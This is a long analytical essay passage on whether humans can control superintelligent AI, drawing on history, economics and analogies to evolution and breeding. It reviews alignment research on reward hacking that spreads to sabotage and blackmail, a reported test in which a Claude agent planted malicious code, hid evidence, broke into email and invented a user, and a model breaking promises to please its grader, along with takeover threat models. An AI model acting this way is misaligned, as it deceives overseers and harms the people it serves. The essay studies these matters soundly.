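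Rules for people can still determine who trains a more powerful AI and how soon. This matters a great deal if researchers can use the extra time to learn how to control it. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only this much for their own proposal. They expect deterrence to postpone superintelligence, and they write that if people start AI self-improvement at full speed with today's safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default".

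## Cases of weaker parties controlling stronger ones

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, worries about superintelligence because less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He told CNN in May 2023 that there are "very few examples" of this, and Korn, in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, quotes him as adding that he had no solution. By August 2025 he had settled on an exception, the baby that controls its mother, which Fortune (2025) quoted him calling the only model people have. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there are "not many examples in nature". According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

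The lack of examples of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one is weak evidence about how often such control would fail, because there have been hardly any attempts. Chimpanzees, for example, have never tried to govern people. The lack of examples mostly means that nobody has a success to copy. People have often tried to control something stronger than themselves in other ways, such as a large company or an army, and those attempts are more informative.

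### A mother and her baby

In Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), Hinton explains why he thinks a baby can control its mother. Evolution made mothers unable to bear the sound of crying, gave them hormonal rewards for looking after the baby, and made them care about it. Hinton wants developers to build AI that cares about people in the same way. Such an AI could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but he thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off because the baby would suffer.

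The mother and baby example involves alignment but not the other parts of control. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't overrule her about vaccinations or stop her from leaving. Hinton accepts this limit, as he expects that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, and to persuade whoever is in charge of the off switch not to use it. He therefore thinks the work has to go into making the AI not want to take over.

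Hinton argues that an AI will want to survive because it can't achieve its other goals otherwise. If its main goal were people's welfare, survival would be a means to that, and it would have no reason to sacrifice people in order to survive. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an essay on a 2026 interview, objects that an AI would reason its way to self-preservation, whereas caring would only be a preference from training. The essay concludes that self-preservation would win when the two conflicted, but this doesn't follow if the AI wants to survive for the sake of people's welfare.

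It is hard to know whether training would make an AI care about human welfare or only respond to signs of it. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because the chick's begging calls sound like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The cuckoo is arguably another exception to Hinton's rule. An AI that had learned to respond to signs of human welfare might be fooled in the same way, or might learn to produce the signs itself.

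### Companies and states

In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis (2025) says Hinton is arguably wrong, because people already control things with superhuman abilities. No individual could build an airliner or fight a war, but companies and states can, and people have mostly steered them to benefit humans. Bowkis adds that this has worked only when a few people got a similarly powerful body to impose penalties and rewards, as with sanctions between states and European Union laws on social media companies.

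Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a useful case because its cars behaved differently under inspection, as AI models sometimes do. From 2009 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working on a small grant, drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board and reported that one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen, which had almost 600,000 employees, explained the results away for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models for sale.

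A few academics caught the company, but it took a government to stop it, which fits Bowkis's account. However, a company gets its superhuman abilities by dividing work among people who are not much cleverer than its regulators. An outsider can understand each of its decisions, and anyone involved can confess. A superintelligence might make plans that no person could understand, and it would have no employees who could report it.

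Bowkis suggests applying the method to AI through "debate", in which two equally capable models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Honesty would be the winning strategy if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. Bowkis concedes that people may not be able to judge a debate between sufficiently powerful systems.

### What economists know about delegation

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent. The principal-agent problem arises when the agent's goals differ from the principal's and the principal can't see everything the agent does.

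Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project that succeeds 80% of the time if the manager works hard and 40% of the time otherwise. Hard work costs the manager the equivalent of £10,000 in effort. The owner sees only whether the project succeeded, so the owner offers a bonus of $b$ thousand pounds for success and nothing for failure. The manager will work hard if

$$0.8b - 10 \ge 0.4b$$

which means the bonus must be at least £25,000. A hard-working manager then expects to receive 0.8 × £25,000, or £20,000, for effort worth £10,000. The additional £10,000 is an "agency rent", which the owner pays because nobody can watch the manager all day.

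More generally, if the project succeeds with probability $p$ when the manager works and $q$ when the manager doesn't, and the work costs $c$, the rent is

$$\frac{qc}{p-q}$$

A more able manager, who succeeds 95% of the time by working hard, gets a smaller rent of about £7,300. But if luck matters more, so that hard work raises the chance of success only from 70% to 80%, the owner must pay a rent of £70,000 to get hard work. In this model, the owner's difficulty depends much more on how well the owner can infer the manager's conduct from the result than on the manager's ability.

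Robin Hanson made a broader version of this point in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AIs pursue easily measured targets and gradually gain influence until people can't recover control. Hanson answered that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet find that they earn only modest rents. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide what they do, when results are noisy, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can coordinate. They haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to run the kingdom, and doubted that a less capable minister would leave the child better off.

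Edward V became king of England in 1483, aged twelve. His uncle Richard, an experienced soldier and administrator, became his protector and took the crown within three months, and the boy disappeared. Louis XIV became king of France in 1643, aged four, and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him until 1661. Mazarin used his position to amass one of the largest private fortunes in France, but he left the crown stronger. Both men were very able, but Richard had a claim to the throne. Mazarin, an Italian-born cardinal, could never be king of France and would probably have been ruined if Louis had fallen.

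The economists' models can't show which of the two an AI would resemble. Nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, though not which one the agent does take. Suppose the manager can also forge a success, at a cost of £5,000. Forgery earns the manager £20,000 after costs, twice as much as honest work, and the owner pays £25,000 for nothing. An owner who knows that forgery is possible can check for it, but no owner could learn that from a model. Very few models have an agent who understands the situation better than the principal does, and most assume that a court will enforce the contract.

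Hanson is right that an agent's intelligence alone doesn't ruin its principal, and that anyone who says AI is a special case has to explain why. Two good candidate reasons are the lack of a court to enforce agreements with AIs and the possibility that an AI will do something its principal didn't foresee. Modest rents don't refute Christiano, because his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AIs accumulate and later use against people. Rents measure only what an agent takes while doing the job, so they don't capture what it does with the proceeds afterwards.

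Contracts between people have gaps too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a contract for peas that doesn't mention what happens if they are rotten, and suggests that economic research on such gaps could help with AI alignment. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists have already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers are now naming, such as an agent waiting to act on a hidden goal. That may save researchers some work. But a judge can fill a gap in a contract for peas because everyone involved roughly agrees on what a buyer of peas wants, and an AI system may not share that kind of understanding.

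Field reports Christiano's account of a 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The agent hid the evidence from the person who maintained the code, broke into that person's email, and invented a second user to argue that the change was reasonable. Few people writing rules for a coding assistant would think to forbid it from inventing a user, which leaves a wide gap in the rules.

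### Armies

Armies have the weapons and would win a fight against the government ministers who control them, yet in most democracies generals take orders, retire on schedule and accept budgets they dislike.

Legislatures control the army's pay and equipment. Many states divide their troops and police among several services with separate commanders, and move officers between posts so that they don't build a personal following. A coup also needs many people to act together, and each risks prison or death if the others hold back. In Spain in February 1981, rebels seized the parliament at gunpoint and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned the other regional commanders and condemned the coup on television. Most of the army stayed in barracks, and the rebels in parliament gave up the next day.

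Such control also often fails. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010, 227 of them successful. Coups are concentrated in poor countries and in those that have already had one, so the total is a poor guide to the risk in any particular state.

Chile had seemed fairly safe from a coup because its army had largely stayed out of politics for four decades. When the army's commander, Carlos Prats, resigned in August 1973, he recommended Augusto Pinochet as a loyal successor, and President Salvador Allende appointed him. Nineteen days later Pinochet helped lead the coup in which Allende died, and he ruled until 1990. He later claimed to have planned it well in advance, but other plotters said he had joined only in the last few days. Allende couldn't have told from Pinochet's record whether he was hiding his aims or was a loyal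 officer who would change sides when the chance came, and the result for Allende would have been much the same either way.

Using one armed force to restrain another creates a different problem, because the restraining force can take power itself. In March 193 soldiers of the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered Pertinax and auctioned the throne. Cassius Dio, then a senator in Rome, writes that Didius Julianus won by promising each soldier 25,000 sesterces. Nobody in the city could stop the Guard, but Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, could. He marched on Rome, replaced the guardsmen with his own soldiers and became emperor, and the senators did not regain their power.

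Hinton told Zhao that if one superintelligent "mother" turned against people, only other AI mothers could control her. Perhaps they could, but people would then depend on whichever AIs won, much as the senators had to rely on Severus.

### Small forces and large empires

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks history refutes the claim, made by some people, that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. His 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* discusses three campaigns of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers and brought down the Aztec Empire. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized key ports around the Indian Ocean.

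Kokotajlo attributes these successes to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro copied Cortés's tactic of taking the ruler hostage, and the Portuguese had spent decades building forts along the African coast. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it.

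Critics reply that European diseases did most of the work. The campaigns differed enough to test this.

| | Invaders | Local allies | Disease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, June 1520 | Over 1,000 Spaniards | A few thousand | Smallpox had not reached the city | The Aztecs drove the invaders out and killed hundreds |
| Tenochtitlan, May–August 1521 | About 900 Spaniards | Tens of thousands or more | Smallpox had killed a ruler and many inhabitants | The city fell |
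| Cajamarca, Peru, November 1532 | 168 Spaniards | Very few | An earlier epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor | The Spaniards captured the emperor Atahualpa |
| Malacca, 1511 | About 1,000 Portuguese and Indian soldiers | A few foreign merchants | Played no part | The city fell |

In Mexico, Spanish steel, horses and guns were not enough to defeat the Aztecs in 1520. By the following summer, Cortés had improved his technique by building thirteen small warships to control the lake around the Aztec capital, but the epidemic and his allies were larger changes. The allies made up nearly all of his army and came mostly from peoples who had fought the Aztecs or paid tribute to them. Spanish accounts tend to understate this help. Gardiner also warns in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers recast exploitation as a just war, so even the basic story comes from witnesses with a stake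 in how it was told.

In Peru, technique explains more of the first Spanish victory. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa's retinue in an enclosed square, with horses and steel weapons the Incas had never faced, and killed thousands without losing a man. Civil war explains much of what followed, because Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar, and many of Huáscar's supporters joined the Spaniards. The Incas also learned to fight the Spaniards more effectively. In 1536 they besieged Cuzco for months and destroyed several Spanish relief columns in mountain passes, and an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

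At Malacca, ships carrying cannon gave the Portuguese a real advantage, and disease can't explain their success. But they were taking ports rather than governing an empire. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to rival merchants.

Kokotajlo didn't change his view after reading more history. Even if disease had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Critics answer that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, which reduces its strength by far more than 90%. But the estimated loss of roughly 90% happened over the following century, not during the two years of the conquest. Disease helped Cortés a great deal, but the conquest was still not easy.

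The conquests show that an attacker need not start out stronger than everyone else. Cortés needed only enough strength to be a useful ally to people who already wanted to fight the Aztecs. An AI that could pay and persuade people might find allies in the same way, so humans' greater numbers offer little protection. But nothing suggests that Cortés was more intelligent than the rulers he defeated, so the conquests are better evidence about the advantages of experience and a divided enemy than about the advantages of intelligence.

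### The East India Company

The British East India Company conquered much of India and also escaped the control of its principals. At Plassey in 1757, its commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. Clive had already arranged for Mir Jafar, an opposing general, to hold back his troops. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of around 200,000.

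The East India Company's directors in London wanted a trading business and often objected to expensive wars. But exchanging letters with Bengal could take a year, so their officers in India made their own decisions. Clive personally received £234,000 after the Battle of Plassey. Parliament first gained real control over the Company in 1773, when the directors needed a loan to avoid bankruptcy. Parliament set up a government board to supervise them in 1784, ended the Company's trade in 1833, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a major rebellion in India.

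Britain thus took 85 years to bring the Company under control. The Company needed a charter and credit from London, and many of its officers hoped to retire in England with their fortunes. It had also needed permission from India's rulers until it had its own army and tax revenue. Indians did not regain control of their country until 1947.

### Collections of disasters

This list is easy to extend. A 2026 catalogue, written with extensive help from an AI, gives precedents for thirteen ways in which a superintelligence could go wrong. Its examples of takeover alone include Norman knights, the Bolsheviks, rabbits in Australia, and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI five days after the board dismissed him. It cites revolutionary parties, religious orders, government departments and cancer as examples of how very different goals tend to lead to the pursuit of power.

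These cases show that a weaker party can take control of a stronger one, but the catalogue includes only cases that went badly, so it can't show how often this happens. Spanish expeditions, for example, often failed. In 1528 about 300 men under Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida, and four survived. A fairer sample would include failed expeditions, armies that did not seize power, and ministers who gave back power when a young king came of age.

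The cases also differ as analogies, and putting them under one heading makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. Rabbits spread through Australia because they bred quickly and had few predators, so their case is a reason to worry about software that copies itself, but not about software that plans cleverly. The Bolsheviks did plan, and they took over telephone exchanges and railway stations when the government had almost no loyal troops left in the capital.

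### Why weaker parties keep control

Weaker parties that kept control of stronger ones usually had several advantages, which people may or may not have over advanced AI.

One source of control is having rival agents to turn to. Regulators could punish Volkswagen because its customers could buy cars from competitors, and Juan Carlos could turn to commanders who hadn't joined the coup. Several companies now build frontier models, which helps. But copies of a single model share the same weights, so they may all make the same choice without conspiring, whereas a plotting general has to guess who will follow. The invented user on GitHub also shows that an AI can fake an independent opinion. And if two models could both gain by deceiving the judge, debate between them would offer little protection.

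Agents also behave better when they need the principal, as Mazarin needed Louis. AI now depends heavily on people, who make its chips and supply its electricity. But people are coming to depend on AI too, which is why Hinton worries about the off switch. He imagines an AI explaining that if anyone turned it off, the power would fail and people would starve, and this might be true. The advantage people get from AI's dependence on them should last for some years and then weaken as AI takes over more essential work, especially if robots can maintain the machinery.

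People can inspect an AI more closely than any government can inspect a general. They can run the same model through a situation a thousand times, record everything it writes, and examine or alter its weights. Bowkis discusses an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that this access should make AI easier to control than humans, and replies that even a small failure rate would be a serious concern when a failure could be catastrophic. Even with this access, nobody can yet reliably recognise a bad intention in a set of weights, whereas the West Virginia researchers could recognise dirty exhaust when they measured it.

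Slow change has saved many principals in otherwise weak positions. Parliament could spend 85 years dealing with the East India Company because the Company did not become thousands of times more capable between 1773 and 1858. Japan also had time to adapt, and it kept its independence. More than a decade passed between China's defeat in the First Opium War and the arrival of American warships in 1853, and about fifteen more years passed before a new Japanese government began to rebuild the country on Western lines. If AI research speeds itself up, people would have comparable time only if companies or governments deliberately held back the pace.

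Finally, human agents want many of the same things as their principals. Soldiers hesitate to fire on crowds that might include their relatives, and executives are afraid of prison. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but it's unclear how much they pick up the motives in it rather than just the way of talking. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes a reply to Hinton from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who says that AI researchers are creating "interactive fiction", not beings. Lichtenberg comments that if Marcus is right, much of the urgency disappears. That seems too quick, because a program without any inner life can still break into someone's email, and no shame or fear of prison would hold it back.

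Hinton thinks developers could still build AI that cares about people, but he doesn't expect competition between companies to produce it. He compares their race to fighting between bands of chimpanzees, which he thinks left humans loyal to their own group and capable of great cruelty to others.

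## Evolution, breeding and upbringing as models of training an AI

In his remark about chimpanzees, Hinton assumes that competition shapes the character of whatever it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares instead use evolution to argue that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants. Ancestors who enjoyed sex and sweet, fatty food tended to have more descendants, so people today enjoy both. But hardly anyone tries to spread their genes as widely as possible, and people have invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

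Training an AI also selects for behaviour, by strengthening whatever scores well. It may therefore produce a capable system whose goals merely coincided with high scores during training. The human case also suggests that tests may fail to reveal such goals. For most of history, sex led to children so often that an observer could hardly have told which of the two people wanted. The difference became obvious only when people learned to have sex without conceiving.

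Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim in their 2025 book, concluding that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents the book's chapter on evolution as a caution to anyone who expects that selecting for friendly answers will produce friendly AIs. Human evolution proves that such a mismatch can happen, but a single case can't support "vanishingly unlikely". Any stronger conclusion depends on how closely AI training resembles natural selection.

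The mismatch is also easy to exaggerate. Human genes have spread very successfully, since there are more than 8 billion people. But in more than half of the world's countries, women now have too few children to keep the population steady, many of them by choice.

### Genomes and weights

Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection had very coarse control over what people came to want. It acts only on the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four kinds, so it holds about 6 billion bits. A brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even if the genome did nothing but set those connections, it would have only one bit for roughly every 17,000 of them.

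Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains an AI model, works out for every weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts it accordingly. Barnett and colleagues think this is much more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, since learning also changes the connections that produce behaviour. In their view, evolution resembles someone who designs a learning program and then has no control over what it learns.

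In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope compared the genome to an AI's training code and the brain's connections to its weights. On his account, people like ice cream because the genome built a brain that finds sugar and fat rewarding, and the reward from eating ice cream made them want more. Pope finds it unsurprising that a learner comes to like what it was rewarded for, and he concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour, which he admits isn't easy. He adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them want it, whereas AI models learn a great deal about what people value.

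Pope also argues that comparing ancient and modern behaviour exaggerates how much one trained system will change when it leaves training, because each generation learns afresh from different experiences. The argument works well for ice cream but less well for contraception. The pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and within five years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it, so their behaviour changed without a new upbringing once they had the option.

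The objection about coarse control also has a limit. Adjusting every weight gives developers fine control over what a model does on the training examples, but doesn't let them determine whether it aims, for instance, to write good code or only to pass the tests. The model's understanding of what people value doesn't help much here, because it can understand a value without acting on it. So Barnett and colleagues have identified a difference that is relevant by Bartha's tests, but it removes only one cause of the human mismatch. The other cause was that two aims coincided for a long time and then diverged, which can happen in AI training too.

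### Breeding for temperament

Paul Christiano considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggested animal breeding instead. He expected that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would turn out that way, at least within the present range of human abilities. He thought the breeding programme might break down only far beyond that range if the smartest of the friendly people ran it carefully. Still, the same essay says that powerful AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity.

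The best-known breeding experiment of this kind supports him. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. His team let only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females reproduce. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the work, reported that 18% of the pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. That share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and to 70 to 80% by 1999. The breeders didn't need to know how a fox's brain works, which is encouraging for developers who can't interpret a model's weights.

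Breeders can also select for a trait without noticing. Hens that lay the most eggs in a shared cage may do so partly by bullying the others. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages by their combined output instead, and the yearly death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to under 9% in the fourth. Someone who had counted only each hen's eggs would have thought that selecting individual hens was working. Critics of the breeding analogy expect more unnoticed selection with AI, because breeders start from an animal whose traits they know, while developers don't know all the traits to check.

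A fox also can't work out what the breeder is looking for, so Belyaev's team could trust that a fox approaching a hand wasn't acting tame in order to be allowed to breed. Developers already have to worry about models that recognise when they are being tested, and more so as the models become more capable than the people checking them. Christiano partly allows for this by having the breeders improve along with those they breed, but that means relying on each generation of AI to judge the next.

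### Raising a child

Barnett and colleagues give moneylending as an example of successful upbringing. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. But such an upbringing predicts people's opinions better than their conduct. The medieval Church condemned interest, yet merchants who had grown up with that teaching still charged it by hiding it in their exchange rates.

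The result of an upbringing also depends on what the learner starts with. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, treating the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to many spoken phrases, but she never spoke. Human children inherit dispositions that help them learn morals from adults. An AI model has no such inheritance, but by the time developers start to teach it how to behave, it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which may help in some of the same ways.

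Parents also start out much stronger and more knowledgeable than their children, and they stay that way for years. Children sometimes grow up much cleverer than their parents and seldom harm them, but that gap in intelligence is small compared with the one between people and a superintelligence. No parent has had to raise a child who understood the parent's methods better than the parent did.

### What each model predicts

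All three analogies are consistent with an AI that behaves well in training, so good behavior there can't show which one fits best. They differ in what they imply about how the AI will behave when the situation changes.

| Model of training | Prediction about a trained AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Its goals fit the training scores but differ from what developers intended, in ways they can't foresee | Intended behaviour continues in new situations, or fails in ways that developers can predict |
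| Breeding | The traits that trainers check and reward carry over, with side effects in traits they don't check | Good behaviour disappears when the model has reason to think nobody rewards it |
| Upbringing | Its character depends on early examples and on how its teachers explain the lessons | The same rewards produce the same character, whatever the explanation |

An OpenAI experiment fits the hopeful half of the breeding prediction. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of measures, including some outside the areas they were trained in, and the gains persisted when people tried to make them misbehave. Experiments that reward bad behaviour are more revealing, because they can show what a model learns besides the behaviour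 being rewarded.

### Rewarding a model for cheating

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on programming tasks who learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that correct code failed. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The instructions hinted at these tricks, and reinforcement learning rewarded any solution that passed.

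Jose and Stastny then put the model in situations that had nothing to do with programming. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence for the firm's AI programme by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AI. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more often than models trained on the same tasks without the loopholes. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely removed the difference, although they still cheated.

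The evolution analogy would lead people to expect the spread from code to blackmail, since nobody rewarded blackmail. The effect of the added instruction fits the upbringing analogy better. A child who learns to bluff at poker doesn't usually become a liar, because the adults have explained that bluffing is part of the game. The model's tasks and tricks stayed the same, and the instruction accounted for most of the difference in how it behaved elsewhere. The remedy may not be dependable, though, because researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

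A further experiment by Jose and Stastny fits the upbringing model poorly. Instead of adding the instruction during the reinforcement learning that taught cheating, they first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. Like the medieval merchants, the model picked up the approved opinion, and it described cheating favourably even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning it behaved worse, with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents were too few to break a link between cheating and wickedness that the model had learned from far more text in pre-training. They tested only one model and one set of tasks.

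Researchers still disagree about why a narrow lesson spreads to unrelated behavior, which also happens without reinforcement learning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave a model extra training on code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the spread to a pattern of internal activity that exists before the extra training. Blocking the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without the extra training raised them to as much as 45.4%. This supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that misbehaving models show human vices learned from human writing rather than alien drives. But *Not All Misalignment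 Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against each other.

The effect is also less general than the early reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually prevented it with little loss of performance. But larger models tended to show it more strongly, so the problem may not fade as AI improves.

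### Following the grader

The programming experiments do not show what a model is aiming at when it behaves well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in saved copies of OpenAI's o3, taken early and late in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. It tests whether the model followed its developers' wishes or the grader, the automatic process that scores its work. Because the two usually agree, the researchers had to separate them.

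Researchers trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. One version's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other version's documents said the reverse. In a programming task, the model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
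|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. In one transcript, it recalled that the leaders objected to broken promises, reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed, and broke the promise. This counts against a simple version of the breeding analogy, because the trait that trainers thought they were rewarding could disappear when the model had reason to think the reward had changed.

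The result is also an imperfect match for evolution. People did not end up wanting genetic fitness, which natural selection favoured, whereas the late copy of o3 seems to have moved closer to what its training favoured, the grader's approval. If this is typical, developers get what they train for, but so literally that many of them would regret it. This failure is more predictable than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but it could be just as dangerous if a capable system found a way to control its own grader.

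Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied one training run and mostly short tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader, although that wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew so much between the early copy and the late one.

### Early examples

If upbringing is a good model, the text an AI is trained on early should affect how it behaves later. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high. Each model then had to choose between a good action and a bad one in situations such as designing a successor. The first model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the second 9%. On questions about topics that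 the invented documents had not covered, the rates were 40% and 6%.

Much of the advantage survived post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. But a model trained on extra stories about *badly* behaved AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training, which we wouldn't expect from child-rearing. Perhaps the stories taught it to recognise bad behaviour, which gave post-training something definite to discourage.

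Choosing the right answer on a questionnaire is also much easier than behaving well at work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the idea on other models. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the improvement appeared in tests that resembled the documents but often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training.

### When there is direct evidence

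In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist promises empirical evidence and then brings up human evolution, when the optimist had been hoping for evidence about AI. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the same complaint. It argues that researchers can now observe how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations, and that even poor evidence of this kind is much better than an analogy.

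That is right for any question the experiments can answer. Drug researchers treat results from mice in much the same way. Before anyone has taken a new drug, its effects on mice are some of the best evidence available. After a trial in people, the mouse results matter mainly for questions the trial couldn't test, such as what happens at doses too dangerous to give people.

Evolution should therefore count for very little as an analogy for present models. The experiments have already made both extreme positions harder to hold. A single added instruction can change how far bad behaviour spreads, so the results of training are not hopelessly unpredictable. But a model that learns to cheat on code can then turn to blackmail, so developers cannot be confident of getting what they train for unless they understand far better than they do now what their training rewards.

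Nobody can run these experiments on a superintelligence. In all of them, people could recognise the bad behaviour, and the models could do little about being caught. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all the results and still expect good behaviour to fail once an AI has options that it never had in training. Their critics can reply that the only evidence for this is one species, produced by a much cruder process. Applying the experiments to a superintelligence also requires extrapolation, so evolution still counts as some evidence, because it is the only known case of a selection process producing a general intelligence that went on to transform its surroundings. That is a good reason to distrust a clean test record, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability of failure.

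The analogy may be more useful as a source of experiments, like Franklin's list of the properties of lightning. It suggests looking for two aims that always go together in training and separating them on purpose, as Højmark and colleagues did with the grader and the developers. Researchers can repeat this with each new generation of models, as long as they can still tell which aim the model is following.

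## Whether there is only one chance

Researchers who catch a model cheating can change its training and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this stops being possible once an AI is strong enough to take over, because people wouldn't survive a serious mistake. Their book, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, divides AI development into a time before that gap and a time after it. Engineers can test their ideas only before, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try". The argument has five steps:

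1. At some point, AI will be able to disempower humanity if it tries.
2. From then on, people couldn't correct a serious failure of alignment.
3. People can test their methods of alignment only before that point.
4. Conditions after that point will differ from conditions before it in ways that affect whether the methods work.
5. So the methods must work the first time people rely on them.

The "first critical try" is the first occasion on which people couldn't recover from a failure of alignment. A reader's detailed reply to Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) calls a try critical if failure would be unacceptable, and first to the extent that earlier tries were different in important ways. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts safely to a space station, the eleventh flight is critical for the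 astronauts on board, but it is hardly a first try. A prototype toaster is a first try but not a critical one, because the engineer can build another if it burns out. Steps 1 and 2 make the try with AI critical, and steps 3 and 4 make it a first try.

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that any risk people couldn't recover from involves a critical try. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water is poisoned. People don't worry about this because the water is almost certainly fine.

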